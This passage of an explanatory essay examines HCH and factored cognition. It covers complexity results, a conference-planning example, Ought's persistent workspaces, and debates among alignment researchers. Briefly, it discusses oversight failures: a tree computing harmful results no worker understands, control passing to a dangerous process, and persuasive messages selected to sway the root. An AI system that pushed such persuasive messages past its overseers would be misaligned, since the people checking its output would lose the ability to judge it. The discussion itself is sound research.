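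Hubinger soon extended the claim to exponential time in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020). A computation that runs for exponential time may also use exponential memory, in which case no worker could write a snapshot of it into a question. A commenter under his earlier post gave a short version of the solution. The tree simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape of cells and reads or writes one symbol at a time. Instead of seeing the whole tape, workers answer questions like "What symbol is in cell *x* at time *t*?" and "Is the head at cell *x* at time *t*?" Only the cell under the head can change, and the head moves at most one cell per step, so each answer follows from a few answers about time *t* − 1. At time 0, a worker reads the answer off the original input. The numbers *x* and *t* can be exponentially large and still fit in a question, because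 a number near 2^100 takes only about 100 binary digits to write.

Each question is about an earlier moment than the one before, so the chain of questions always ends and Christiano's worry about endless questions doesn't apply.

Hubinger's write-up contains two small mistakes. When the head has just left a cell, his strategy reports the symbol the head read there instead of the one it wrote, so whatever the simulated machine writes is lost. His strategy also starts the machine on a blank tape, so the machine never receives its input. Both mistakes are easy to fix by having the worker look up the written symbol in the machine's rules and copy the starting symbols from the question. With those changes, the proof works and weak HCH accesses EXP.

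The drawback is that the tree now has as many levels as the computation has steps, which can be exponentially many, and many of its questions are repeated. Suppose each worker asks for the full contents of three neighbouring cells at the previous moment, including whether the head is there. After ten steps, the bottom of the tree has 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 questions, although the whole tree contains only 121 different ones.

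EXP is also the upper limit for weak HCH if every question and answer has to stay within a fixed polynomial length. There are then only exponentially many possible questions, and a computer could fill in a table of all their answers in exponential time, starting with the questions that need no help. Strong HCH is not limited to EXP because its messages can refer to texts of any length, and Hubinger shows that it accesses every problem a computer can decide.

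Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, prove a similar theorem for language models that make context-free calls to themselves. If the model can read text of length *S*(*n*) at once, and *S*(*n*) is at least the length of the input, then it can solve problems that take time exponential in *S*(*n*). As in the earlier theorem, the calls may have to be exponentially deep, and without memoization the repeated calls increase the total amount of text. A call that needs a fact from a long document must also still obtain the part of the document that contains it.

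They conclude that every computable problem has a recursive decomposition. This claim is much weaker than the factored cognition hypothesis. The decomposition comes from taking an algorithm that already solves the problem and asking about its steps one at a time. As with Ought's point about pointers, someone must first devise the algorithm. Even then, the workers would answer questions about symbols in cells, without using their understanding of conferences or medicine.

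Some commenters on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* had related doubts. One found these proofs less convincing than the original one for debate, because nobody expects the systems to work by simulating Turing machines. Another pointed out that a problem can be in P without anyone knowing how to solve it. A program that already contains a proof of Fermat's last theorem can print it in constant time, but that doesn't help someone find a proof. A third noted that complexity classes describe how effort grows with the size of a problem, whereas people have fixed limits. A person can solve a small puzzle from a class that is hard in general, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though that problem is in P.

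Another objection is that if nobody can build machines that solve problems outside P, nobody can build the perfectly trained models that the proofs describe. Safety arguments that assume such models would then not cover the ones people do build. The reply was that researchers would need guarantees that also hold for imperfect models, but that knowing what happens in the ideal case is still useful. Hubinger called his proofs something like analogies that give a sense of how powerful each proposal is in theory. I read them even more narrowly here, as showing that isolation alone doesn't prevent a tree from doing reciprocal work, but very little about the resources this would take.

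### What the root has to know beforehand

All of these methods assume that the root can name the shared quantities in advance. If it misses one, the answers may not reveal the omission. Suppose the conference budget rises to 110 and the root knows that the venue and the programme share the money, but not that some programmes need a bigger venue. If it asks both workers for their best choice under each possible split and compares the totals, it will pick the medium venue with the star programme, the mismatched pair from before, because their total of 17 is the highest.

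The methods also assume that the root can list the possible settings. Three venues are easy to list, and the root can try budgets in steps of ten. But if the shared quantity is the interface between two halves of a program, each setting is a document. With 26 letters and the space, there are about 10<sup>143</sup> possible descriptions of just 100 characters. In practice the root asks about a handful of candidates, so the result can be no better than the best of them.

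An unbounded tree could try every possible text, as Savitch's recursion tries every midpoint, but it would then rely heavily on the remaining assumption, that nodes answer correctly. A root that keeps the highest-rated option tends to favour options that someone has overrated. If the worker on the large venue misreads the value of the basic programme as 7, the root gets a total of 17 and books the wrong venue. Workers would overrate many of the possible texts, perhaps including something like cousin_it's brainwashing answer.

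Errors at the bottom of a tree can matter in the same way. In the midpoint search, a single false "yes" can make an impossible journey look possible. If each of the 8,000 bottom answers had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them were right would be about 1 in 3,000. HCH does better because its machine always gives the same answer to the same question. There are only 100 different questions at the bottom, so the chance that every answer is right is about 90%, but because the answers never vary, asking again can't reveal a mistake.

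*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about newer versions of debate, states a similar condition. Its guarantees hold if people can judge each step of the broken-down computation, and it acknowledges the natural complaint that some computations may not break down into steps people can judge.

Open-ended work often fails to meet the first two assumptions. Someone planning a book can choose the audience, length and main terms in advance and fix them in every question. But the author of chapter 9 may discover that a definition in chapter 3 doesn't support the argument, when nobody had realized that the two chapters shared that definition. For someone designing a theory, the right settings may not exist yet, because finding a good central concept is most of the job. The root can first ask workers what the parts are likely to share, which catches whatever they can foresee. If a worker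 finds another link halfway through, they can report it, and the root can start again with a longer list of conditions. Each new quantity with three settings triples the number of questions for every branch that depends on it.

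## What do follow-up messages and revisable answers add?

When a worker finds out halfway through that the star programme needs the large venue, a root that can only ask new questions has to start again. A real conference organiser would phone the venue worker back or correct the one wrong line. Ought's taxonomy describes several additions to the question tree that allow something similar. Some let workers revise their answers in response to each other, which Thompson called mutual adjustment, while others only make it easier to move information around.

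### Pointers to data

Pointers are the simplest addition. The root creates one by putting square brackets around part of a question. For example, it might ask "Which programme should we run in [venue brochure] with 50 left?" The programme worker could then open just the page with the room sizes.

However, the programme worker can read only what the root has pointed to. If the root hasn't chosen a venue, it has no text about the chosen venue to point to, so the two choices depend on each other as much as before.

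Ought notes that pointers also make memoization more powerful. If a worker acts without opening a pointer, the system can reuse that action whatever the pointer leads to. For instance, many of the steps in counting the items in a list are the same for every list, so a person needs to take those steps only once.

### Calling a node back

In strong HCH, a parent can consult the same node again. Ought, which traces the idea to Christiano's post *Strong HCH*, separates creating a node from asking it something. When the parent creates a node, it gets a pointer, @1, to a worker who hasn't read anything yet. When the parent messages @1, it gets a reply and a new pointer, @2, to the same node as it stands after that exchange. A message to @2 produces @3, and so on.

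Suppose the conference root asked about the venue first and ended up with the large venue and the basic programme, worth 12. It can go back to the venue node and ask for its second choice, which is the medium venue. That costs 30 less and is worth 2 less. The root then asks the programme node what it would do with 30 more in the medium venue. The programme node answers that it would run the good programme, worth 6 more. Switching gains 4 overall, so the root switches and reaches the best plan, worth 16.

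The root could have got the same facts by asking new workers conditional questions. A follow-up to @2 is equivalent to a new question that includes the whole earlier exchange, because @2 differs from a new worker only in having read that exchange. Using a follow-up means the root doesn't have to repeat the exchange, which matters more when the exchange is too long to fit in a question.

With human workers, the saving is smaller than it looks, because nobody can store a person's state of mind and resume it later, let alone twice. Ought therefore treats the written workspace as the node's memory and lets a different person answer each message. When the root sends the venue worker a follow-up, someone else answers it using the first worker's notes. If the notes say only "large, costs 80, worth 10", the new worker has to go through the venues again.

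A node also can't speak up until it receives a message. The worker who read the speakers' contracts can point out that the "medium venue, star programme" plan won't work, but only if someone thinks to ask, whereas a colleague in a meeting could object on hearing the plan. Follow-up messages are therefore most useful when the root already suspects a problem.

### Letting siblings talk

In strong HCH, a message can include pointers to other nodes, so the root can put the venue worker in touch with the programme worker. The plumber and the cabinet-maker needed this kind of contact.

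However, a conversation between siblings doesn't change any answer the root already has. Say the programme node has answered "star", and the root's pointer to it is @5. The venue worker messages @5 that the medium venue would leave 50, and gets back "good" with a new pointer, @6. The root still has @5, whose answer is still "star". For the conversation to make a difference, the venue worker must either return @6 to the root or answer for both parts with "Book the medium venue and run the good programme." In the second case, the venue worker is doing the joined job and consulting the programme node as a specialist.

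If the root puts the workers in touch with each other, each worker talks to its own version of the other node in a separate conversation. The venue worker may return "medium and good" while the programme worker returns "large and basic", and the root still has to choose. Pointers to siblings thus let workers exchange the information needed for mutual adjustment, but someone else has to revise the answers.

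### Answers that stay open

Ought proposes keeping every workspace open after its first reply so that workers can revise its answer. Each workspace starts with an empty answer, and the system keeps showing the workspace to workers, who either make a small improvement or pass. When a worker changes a reply, the system copies the new reply into the parent workspace and marks the parent as stale, meaning someone should look at it again. When a worker rewords a subquestion, the system also marks the child workspace as stale.

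The proposal was partly a response to mistakes. In an ordinary tree, a bad answer is final once the worker submits it, and every node above has to cope with it. But the same arrangement also lets two branches adjust to each other. Suppose someone has provisionally chosen the small venue:

| Call | Workspace | What the worker does | Stale afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Root | Tells the programme branch that the small venue leaves 70 | Programme |
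| 2 | Programme | Answers "basic" | Root |
| 3 | Root | Tells the venue branch that the basic programme leaves 80 | Venue |
| 4 | Venue | Changes "small" to "large" | Root |
| 5 | Root | Tells the programme branch that the large venue leaves 20 | Programme |
| 6 | Programme | Passes, because "basic" is still the best choice | None |

This is mutual adjustment, with messages passing through the root. A worker changed the venue branch's earlier answer because of the choice made in the programme branch.

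New outside information can also trigger revisions. If the large venue raises its price, the system can mark for revision only the workspaces that relied on the old price, leaving the work on speakers' fees unchanged. Ought compares this to self-adjusting computation, where a program reruns only the steps affected by a small change in its input. Likewise, a root that discovers a missing condition late would keep most of its work.

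### Where revision comes to rest

Once nothing is stale, the process stops. In the conference example, the plan it stops at depends on the venue it started from:

| First venue | Revisions | Final plan | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Basic programme, then large venue | Large, basic | 12 |
| Medium | Good programme | Medium, good | 16 |
| Large | Basic programme | Large, basic | 12 |

These are the same two plans that were consistent when the workers asked about each other in a loop. When the branches take turns, each worker improves one choice while the other stays fixed, so a revision never makes a workable plan worse. There are only a few plans, so the improvements must end. But the branches can get stuck with the large venue and the basic programme, because switching to the medium venue alone lowers the value from 12 to 10 and switching to the good programme alone raises the cost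 to 130.

The order of revision also matters. Suppose the current plan is the medium venue with the basic programme, worth 10. If the programme worker revises next, they switch to the good programme and the plan's value rises to 16. If the venue worker revises next, they see 80 left and switch to the large venue, and the plan's value stops at 12.

In Ought's scheme, each worker sees only one workspace, so an algorithm has to choose which workspace comes next. Ought expects this choice to have a large effect on efficiency, but suggests that in theory it may be enough to keep looping over all the workspaces. In the conference example, looping isn't enough if workers only improve their own part. A loop that visits the venue first reaches 12 and stays there.

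Revising both parts at the same time can be worse still. If the workers start again from the medium venue and the basic programme, the venue worker switches to large while the programme worker switches to good, which together cost 130. Each then reacts to the other's new choice, and they return to medium and basic. They can repeat this forever without clearing the stale marks, and if the calls run out while the choices are large and good, the root is left with a plan it can't afford. Branches that depend on each other may therefore have to take turns, even though designers want people to work in parallel to save time.

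### Finding a better resting point

The root can try several starting points and compare the results. Starting once from each venue finds both final plans, and the root picks the one worth 16. This takes seven calls to the two branches, including the calls in which a worker only confirms a choice. The conditional questions gave the same result in three calls.

Conditional questions are therefore the better method for choosing from a short list of venues. Revision is more useful when nobody can list the options in advance, as with the interface between two halves of a large program. One team can draft an interface and the other can point out its problems, so neither has to imagine every possible interface beforehand. Starting from several different drafts reduces the risk of settling on a poor one but doesn't eliminate it.

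Another solution is to let someone change two choices at once, as the root did when it asked the venue node for its second choice. For the ten decisions with three options each, there are 20 ways to change one choice in a given plan and 180 ways to change two. Checking all 200 is far easier than checking 59,049 complete plans, but it misses any improvement that requires three changes together.

A workspace that several workers edit in turn makes such changes easier. Ought describes workspaces with named slots whose contents a worker can replace. If the venue is in slot A and the programme in slot B, one worker can replace both and the next can continue from there, so the combined job can take longer than one person's 15 minutes. But each worker sees only the current version, so a later worker may retry a combination that an earlier one rejected, unless someone has written down the rejection.

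### Looking at the rest of the tree

Reflection lets a worker examine the whole tree of questions and answers and ask subquestions about it. Ought wanted this for failures in which every worker acts sensibly on what they can see but the combined result is still wrong. In the case of the conference plan that cost 140, a worker who inspected the tree could see that the other two had each treated the whole budget as their own.

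Reflection can also include a node's ancestors, the nodes above it on the way to the root. A worker who isn't sure which unit the parent wants can look up what the answer is for instead of messaging the parent. This would have helped the people who counted each YouTube view three times. Vaniver's record of the questions above the current one is a limited form of this.

A worker who looks at a sibling's draft sees the sibling's current choice, which may change once the sibling sees the worker's own. Reflection therefore gives workers information without settling choices that depend on each other. It could still be valuable, because conditional questions work only if the root knows what the branches share. A worker who can see both branches may be the first to notice that the star programme needs the large venue.

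Reflection depends on someone being able to understand the tree. Nobody can read a tree with a million nodes, so workers would have to examine it in pieces, and Ought expects this to be hard, probably for the same reasons that the original problem was hard. A tree of workers that could reason well about large computations could use that ability to repair its own failures, but it may need the ability before reflection is of much use.

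### What a worker is supposed to do

Follow-up messages and revisable answers also affect what counts as a good answer. Ought prefers functional data structures, in which a change creates a new version and leaves the old one unchanged, so a message to @5 produces @6 instead of altering @5. This keeps the worker's instructions simple: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." A worker then affects the rest of the tree only through the parent that asked.

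Suppose the venue worker asks the programme worker, "Could you manage with 20?" With separate versions, the programme worker can say yes, with the basic programme, at a loss of 6. This helps the venue worker and leaves the root's version of the programme node unchanged. But if the reply changed a plan that everyone shared, the programme worker would give away the money for the good programme by answering. They would have to decide whether to help the venue worker who asked, the root that created their node or the conference as a whole. To help the conference well, they would need to understand the whole problem, which factored cognition is supposed to make unnecessary.

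The programme worker might instead insist on the good programme, leaving the venue worker with the medium venue. With these numbers, that produces the best plan. But if the large venue were worth 15 instead of 10, the large venue with the basic programme would be worth 17, which is 1 more than the plan the programme worker insisted on. A worker who sees only the programmes can't tell which case they are in. Anyone training a model on this worker's decisions would have the same trouble judging those decisions.

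Persistent workspaces limit the problem by passing changes one step at a time between parents and children, although a change can still travel far over many steps. Other descriptions of strong HCH give all the nodes a shared memory that they can read and write. Later workers could then build on what earlier ones wrote, which could help with subjects like calculus that no single worker has time to learn. However, a single misleading note could affect workers in every branch.

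For things that workers can't copy into separate versions, such as a conversation with a user, Ought suggests a pointer that only one node can have at a time, so a node that passes it on loses access. Sending a message uses up the pointer, and the reply comes with a new one. If the conference's bank account were behind such a pointer, the two workers couldn't spend the same money twice. But one of them would have to go first, and if that were the venue worker, the result would again be the plan worth 12.

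### When to stop and what to pay for

Someone might always improve a persistent workspace, so it has no final answer to mark when it should return its unused budget. Ought's best guess is that a parent should give each subquestion a small budget at first and add more later if the work seems worthwhile. Adding budget marks the workspace as stale, so that a worker can decide how to use the extra calls. The workspace can still return any budget it doesn't need.

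The system also needs a rule for stopping. It could stop when nothing is stale, but that rule would also let it stop at the plan worth 12. It could continue until the budget runs out, but that wastes calls if it has already found the best plan. To decide when to stop, the root needs some idea of how good a plan could be, such as a rough upper estimate like the one it used to skip the small venue.

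More calls also mean more chances for a mistake. A later worker can correct an earlier error, but a careless one can replace a good answer with a bad one, and the system will pass on the bad answer just as it would a good one. Ought suspects that persistence and error correction are related, but leaves open how.

### Why would a human still split the question?

Strong HCH also raises a problem for iterated amplification. After several rounds of training, the model helping the human may be more capable than they are. If each copy of the model can be asked only one question and then forgets it, the human has to divide the work and combine the answers. But if the human can return to the same copy, with its earlier work intact, they could give it the whole question and keep telling it to continue, and it is unclear why they would still need to manage the work.

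This matters because the human's split is the only explicit one, while the trained model stands in for the levels below. If the human stops splitting questions, the training no longer uses factored cognition. Instead, a model thinks for a long time and oversees the training of its successor. That might work, but it wouldn't have the safety benefits that were the reason for splitting questions.

An obvious response is to tell the human to keep splitting the problem, but the designers then have to decide how often a human may return to the same helper. Forbidding returns gives weak HCH, while allowing unlimited returns lets the human hand over the whole problem. Any limit in between gives up some security for some capability, so strong HCH is a less straightforward improvement than it first appears.

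The objection is weaker against HCH itself, where every node is the same human. If the root gives the entire conference to one copy of Hugh and keeps calling it back, it gets more hours of work, but from someone no better at planning conferences than the root is. If the job is too large for one workspace, that copy has to split it into choosing a venue and planning a programme, then reconcile the two.

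## Is the root questioner a manager?

Someone has to split the conference into a venue question and a programme question, notice when the answers don't fit, and decide what to do. A manager would do this in an organisation, and the root questioner has to do it in a question tree. The root can do most of it, though some parts only by asking many more questions. It does worst with problems nobody expected, and it can't give a job to someone better qualified, because every worker is the same person.

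| A manager's job | The root in weak HCH | The root in strong HCH |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the work | Can do it, but has to start again if the division is bad | Can change the division and go back to workers' earlier notes |
| Set interfaces | Can write a shared choice into each question, if it knows what the parts share | Can also ask workers to comment on a draft |
| Pass information between workers | Can put one worker's answer into a new question | Can also send follow-ups or put workers in touch |
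| Handle exceptions | Hears of a problem only if a worker mentions it in their one answer | Can ask whether anything has come up, but workers can't interrupt |
| Reconcile conflicts | Can compare conditional answers or give both choices to one worker | Can also ask for revisions |
| Reassign work | Can ask a new copy of the same person | Can choose between a new copy and one with the earlier notes |

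Ought's persistent workspaces come close to letting a worker phone the manager about an unexpected problem, but reassigning work is harder to imitate. A manager who gets a poor programme can give the job to someone who has run ten conferences, but the root can only give it to another copy of Hugh. If Hugh can't make sense of a speaker's contract, a copy with the same 15 minutes probably can't either. One proposed remedy is to make each node a small team of people with different skills, and to use different teams at different levels. The root could then choose who does what, but the AI model would have to imitate a more complicated "human".

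### Every parent manages its own children

Every node that asks subquestions manages the nodes below it, so a large tree has managers at every level. The root is like a chief executive who speaks only to department heads. When two workers make incompatible choices, the lowest node that can settle the conflict is their lowest common ancestor, the first node above both of them. A department head can therefore settle conflicts within the department, but not conflicts with other departments.

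If every node has ten children and the tree has three levels below the root, there are 1,000 workers at the bottom. For any one of them, 900 of the other 999 are in a different top-level branch, and only the root is above both. The root reads ten answers, each summarising the work of a hundred workers at the bottom. A careful root puts closely linked jobs in the same branch, as Thompson expected organisations to do, so most of the links it foresees stay low in the tree. It can't plan the branches around links it doesn't foresee, so many of those are likely to cross between branches.

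A worker in the venue branch might agree with the caterer that the kitchen closes at 8 p.m., while a worker in the programme branch schedules talks until 9 with dinner afterwards. The venue branch reports "medium, costs 50, worth 8" and the programme branch reports "good, costs 50, worth 8". The root adds the costs and concludes that the plan works. Both reports are correct, and they are good answers by Harth's measure because they are short, but they leave out that the kitchen closes before dinner.

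The root could ask each branch to list any assumptions that another branch might contradict. If it has pointers, it could also send new workers to compare the branches' full notes, although comparing every pair among 1,000 workers takes 499,500 comparisons. The organiser of a real conference might well hear about the kitchen by accident, at lunch or in a meeting about something else, but isolated workers can't learn about it this way.

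Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, thinks this lack of overview affects safety as well as the quality of the result. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he recalls Christiano describing people who each work for one day and pass around other workers' phone numbers, with nobody understanding the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. If the room orders from a Chinese menu, the person's taste in food has no effect on the order. Yudkowsky argues that, similarly, a worker's good intentions can guide only what the worker understands. If the tree works out something that no single worker understands, nobody in it can tell whether the result is harmful.

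Christiano replied that he had never assumed that well-meaning parts make a well-meaning whole. He thought harm comes from particular kinds of optimisation, and he hoped to combine weak workers without introducing that optimisation. He agreed that well-meaning workers could still carry out a harmful process, and said his approach works only if people can improve the system's abilities without this happening. He thought they disagreed about how far cognitive work can be split up, and suggested finding simple tasks on which their expectations differed and running the experiment.

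Managers don't need to understand every job they supervise, so a partial overview is often enough. The root questioner in the conference example needs to know only costs, values and a few requirements. Yudkowsky's example is much harder. He asks how a tree of workers who know arithmetic, and can learn algebra by the end of their single day, could invent a calculus-based technique for training neural networks. No one in that tree would know enough to judge whether the parts fit together.

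### Are good interfaces scarce?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had worked at several start-ups, attacked the whole approach in a 2022 essay, calling HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy". He labelled the essay a rant and warned that it gave his intuitions and that his considered opinions were usually kinder. He argued that most real bureaucrats are decent people who are trying to help, and that their organisations work badly anyway. He was answering defenders of HCH, who often say that everyone in the tree is trying to help, whereas real bureaucrats play politics.

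His explanation is that good interfaces are scarce. People struggle to find new ways to divide a problem so that the parts fit back together, and anyone who could do it reliably would make a lot of money. In *Coordination as a Scarce Resource*, he describes a car dealership whose marketing staff advertise particular cars. The sales staff don't know which ones, so they are confused when a customer rings about an advertisement. This happens because the two departments sit apart and rarely talk, not because anyone is hiding information. Even if marketing shared its list, someone would have to put it into a form that sales could use. A root could fix this by including the list in both questions, but only if it realised that sales needed it.

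*Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* borrows a story from the design writer Don Norman about the temperature controls on his old fridge. One was labeled for the freezer and the other for the fresh food, but each affected both compartments. A root that followed the labels and asked a different worker to set each compartment's temperature would have divided the job wrongly, because each worker's adjustment would have changed both temperatures.

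A commenter on Wentworth's essay, who had worked on many engineering teams, wrote that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but they have to explain things to each other constantly, until everyone understands much of the others' work. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser is a different algorithm, and a problem with a chip may disappear once someone realises that the customers need something slightly different. The commenter thought the project would collapse if the ten people were replaced with a hundred who each spent a tenth of the time on it.

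The laser and the algorithm are reciprocally interdependent. A conditional question such as "If we changed the algorithm, what laser would we need?" could deal with them, but only someone who knows about both would think to ask it. Wentworth's example was a business owner who knows what the business needs and a lawyer who knows the law, writing a contract together. He expected an owner who was also an expert in contracts to write a much better one. Another commenter attributed that difference to how little two human brains can communicate, which leaves open whether AI systems would have the same trouble.

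Wentworth accepted that some things can be divided well, and gave production lines and competitive markets as examples. He was more hopeful about dividing mathematics than problems that involve the outside world. He worried that using question trees to solve alignment means splitting problems again and again, and that a single subproblem people can't split without missing something important could ruin the result. If there were 100 difficult subproblems and people had an independent 99% chance of splitting each one well, the chance of splitting all of them well would be about 37%.

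That calculation is too pessimistic if the tree has other ways to reach an answer. A parent who gets nowhere with one division can try another, and a subproblem small enough for one worker doesn't need splitting. But the parent has to realise that the first division failed. The conference root that asked about the venue first had no sign of failure, because its plan worth 12 looked fine.

Other commenters objected that companies plainly achieve more than individuals. One said that the sale value of start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator rises roughly in line with their number of employees. Wentworth thought that success usually leads to hiring rather than the other way round, and recalled that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He also pointed out that a hundred people can always match one person by letting that person do the job alone. Factored cognition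 needs the hundred to match that person without any of them doing a large part of the job. The success of companies is poor evidence that this is possible, since employees stay for years and learn how the business works.

### Do copies of one person need managing?

Wei Dai, who has written widely on alignment and decision theory, replied that Wentworth was applying intuitions about human institutions to HCH without showing that they carry over. He said that, unlike the humans in HCH, real people have different interests, even when most of them consciously want to help, and are expensive, so institutions have to economise on them. He wondered whether coordination would still be scarce if you could cheaply add more coordinators.

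Wei Dai's first point came from economic theories of the firm, which try to explain why companies exist and why they waste effort. He said these theories all depend on people wanting different things. If everyone had the same goal, most of the inefficiencies would disappear from the models, and it would be puzzling that large hierarchical firms exist when everyone could work as an independent contractor. People in real organisations also try to get more credit than they deserve, which makes it harder to find out whose work was good. Copies of one helpful person would have much less reason to do that.

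Wentworth had read some of the same research and drawn a different conclusion. He thought it would be hard to work out whose contribution had made the difference even if nobody cared about getting the credit. The start-ups he had worked at had plenty of coordination problems, even though each had only around 20 people, who mostly shared the same aim. He made a similar argument about prices, which economists usually explain by conflicting interests. People also learn from prices how scarce something is, and they need to know that even when they share a goal.

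Another commenter supported him with an example from a shared house early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The housemates spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. Then they agreed that each person could do as they liked if they paid the house $1 for every "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. They trusted each other to report honestly, but the price still saved them most of the negotiation.

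A root can use prices as well. Instead of dividing the conference budget, it could tell both workers to subtract 0.15 from an option's value for every unit of money it costs:

| Option | Value | Cost | Value after subtracting 0.15 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small venue | 4 | 30 | −0.5 |
| Medium venue | 8 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Large venue | 10 | 80 | −2 |
| Basic programme | 2 | 20 | −1 |
| Good programme | 8 | 50 | 0.5 |
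| Star programme | 9 | 60 | 0 |

The venue worker chooses the medium venue and the programme worker chooses the good programme. Together they find the best plan, though neither knows what the other is doing. Any price between 0.1 and 0.2 gives this result. The root wouldn't know that in advance, but it could start low and raise the price until the total fits the budget. At 0.05 the workers choose large and star, which cost 140. At 0.08 they choose medium and star, for 110, and at 0.15 they choose medium and good, for 100. That takes six questions, compared with three for the conditional method. But if ten branches shared the budget, the root could give all ten the same price, without asking about every way of dividing the money.

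Prices don't always work. If the budget were 90, the best workable plan would be the medium venue with the basic programme. The only price that could lead both workers to it is exactly 0.2, and then only through a tie. At lower prices the programme worker wants something better than basic, and at higher prices the venue worker prefers the small venue. A price on money also doesn't account for whether the venue and programme suit each other, so with a budget of 110, a price of 0.08 would produce the same mismatched pair as before.

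Wei Dai agreed that prices can help people who share a goal, but added that they work less well when interests conflict, because each side gains by misstating what something is worth to them. He seems right, and HCH should avoid much of the bargaining and politics that real managers face. But the conference workers were copies of one person with one goal, and they still spent 140 out of 100. People who share a goal have no reason to mislead each other, but they can still be unaware of what the others have chosen.

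### Unlimited free coordinators

Wei Dai's second point, about free labour, bears more directly on missing information. Finding out how an action burdens someone else may be slow, detailed work, but he argued that this matters less in a tree with unlimited free labour. The root can put a coordinator between any two branches, and another above every pair of coordinators. It can also ask all 59,049 questions about ten shared quantities. He wasn't very confident in his argument and was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, but he thought Wentworth still needed to explain why shared goals and free labour together wouldn't be enough.

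Wentworth doubted that extra coordinators would help much. If they did, he would expect organisations to spend more on coordinators than on anything else, and most don't. He gave two reasons to discount this evidence. Managers do much of the hiring and might avoid taking on people who would compete with them for influence, and really good coordinators are extremely expensive. HCH wouldn't have either problem if Hugh happened to be a good coordinator, but if he isn't, none of his copies will be either.

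In a fuller answer to a commenter named Joe in a separate discussion, Wentworth argued that some judgments can't be delegated at all. If you can't tell a real expert from a convincing fake, you probably can't tell which advisers can, so adding more advisers still leaves you unable to decide whom to trust. The root can't delegate the original question either, because if the root words it badly, the workers below have no other way to find out what the root wanted.

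Joe thought that comparing HCH to a bureaucracy understated how much checking it could do. The root could pass its question unchanged to many teams, which would try different approaches and criticise each other's results, as scientists do. More than 99% of the work could go into catching mistakes. If workers had references to nodes further up the tree, they could also ask what an ambiguous question meant. Wentworth objected that someone would still have to know which checks to ask for, and that people watching the tree work wouldn't notice a missing question unless they already knew it was missing.

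Joe has the stronger argument about the kitchen clash. A second team that planned the whole evening in one workspace could easily notice that dinner starts after the kitchen closes, and the root would understand the objection at once. Extra teams help much less when the root can't judge between them. Joe wasn't sure HCH could solve every kind of problem, but he expected a careful tree to report its limits rather than return a confident wrong answer. He also thought Wentworth's complaints applied better to the versions people might actually train, which couldn't run so many teams.

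### Persuasive messages

According to Wentworth, unlimited labour also has a drawback. Suppose a worker deep in the tree ignores their question and instead argues that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the parent finds the argument compelling, they pass it on, and the next parent may do the same. Messages compete for the parent's attention at each level, and the persuasive ones get further whether or not they are true. The root could therefore receive a message selected for its persuasiveness from an enormous number of candidates.

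Nobody in this story has bad intentions. A tree with ten children per node and six levels below the root has a million workers at the bottom. If one in a thousand writes such a message, that makes a thousand messages. If each parent forwards only the most gripping one they receive, the root gets up to ten, each selected from roughly a hundred.

HCH might be worse at stopping these messages than an ordinary organisation. In a company, a report that impresses one manager may bore or annoy the next. In HCH, every node between the writer and the root is Hugh, so an argument that gets past him once has a good chance of getting past him again. Parents could protect themselves by ignoring anything they didn't ask for, but they would then also miss the warning that the star programme needs the large venue, and the tree would be even worse at handling exceptions.

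Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher in the thread, accepted that this kind of selection could become a major problem, but he didn't think the evidence from real institutions showed that it would be enough by itself to make teams useless. Another commenter suggested that HCH is vulnerable mainly because its workers can't test their claims, and asked about giving them a laboratory. Wentworth said this would make him much more optimistic. He even thought copies of himself would probably cope with persuasive messages, since they would be looking out for them. But he distrusted that thought, because he suspected that most people imagine a bureaucracy of themselves would do better than real ones, and that most of them are wrong.

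### Preparing the workers in advance

We have assumed so far that Hugh has no instructions and works out what to do from his question. William Saunders, an alignment researcher, argued that this picture of HCH is incomplete and compared three ways of imagining it. In the first, someone hires Bob through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and Bob splits up questions using his common sense. In the second, a research team led by Alice writes down 100 million possible questions in advance, with the subquestions to ask for each and simple code to combine the answers. This lookup table replaces the human. In the third, Alice's team writes a manual on how to split questions, Bob studies it, and the team checks how well he applies it. Saunders likened this Bob to a translator, who can handle far more sentences than anyone could list in a table.

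Saunders was mainly concerned with safety. He found it hard to trust a growing tree of Mechanical Turk workers not to hand control to some dangerous process, and thought the preparation by Alice's team might prevent this. But a manual could also take over part of a manager's job. For the conference, it might require workers to give the cost and requirements of both their recommended option and their second choice. The venue worker would then report large and medium, and the programme worker would report star and good. From these two answers, the root could see that medium and good are the only pair that fits together within the budget. Another rule might require workers to state any times they have agreed with outside suppliers, so the root would learn when the kitchen closes.

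The manual can cover only the kinds of link its writers have thought of. A commenter raised a similar objection, asking Saunders whether Alice's team would have to notice every important problem of reasoning before the system ran, which HCH was supposed to make unnecessary. Saunders agreed to some extent, but added that a person with a manual can still use judgment, for example by correctly answering a question containing a typo that the lookup table couldn't handle. A human worker might also mention the star programme's requirement without a rule telling them to.

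Shah argued for HCH-like systems partly because their workers can be better prepared. In a human bureaucracy, the effort of teaching everyone an elaborate way of working together grows with the number of people. If every worker is a copy of the same AI model, the designers have to do this only once, so the same effort allows a much more sophisticated protocol. Shah suspected that a better protocol would also have helped the people in Ought's relay experiments, who took turns working on a problem for a few minutes each.

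Wentworth accepted this argument. But he said that if shared preparation was going to make HCH work better than the institutions it resembles, it should be central to the proposals, and testing it on people should be a high priority. He credited Ought with some work in this direction and knew of nobody else doing it.

Wentworth was less impressed by another of Shah's arguments, about size. If each node asks two subquestions, 100 rounds of training approximate a bureaucracy of about 2<sup>100</sup> workers, which could use strategies that no human organisation has tried. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that you could defend almost any idea by supposing that things change completely at some enormous scale. Shah agreed that size is a reason for optimism only if a small group already does at least slightly better than one person, and a medium-sized group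 better than a small one.

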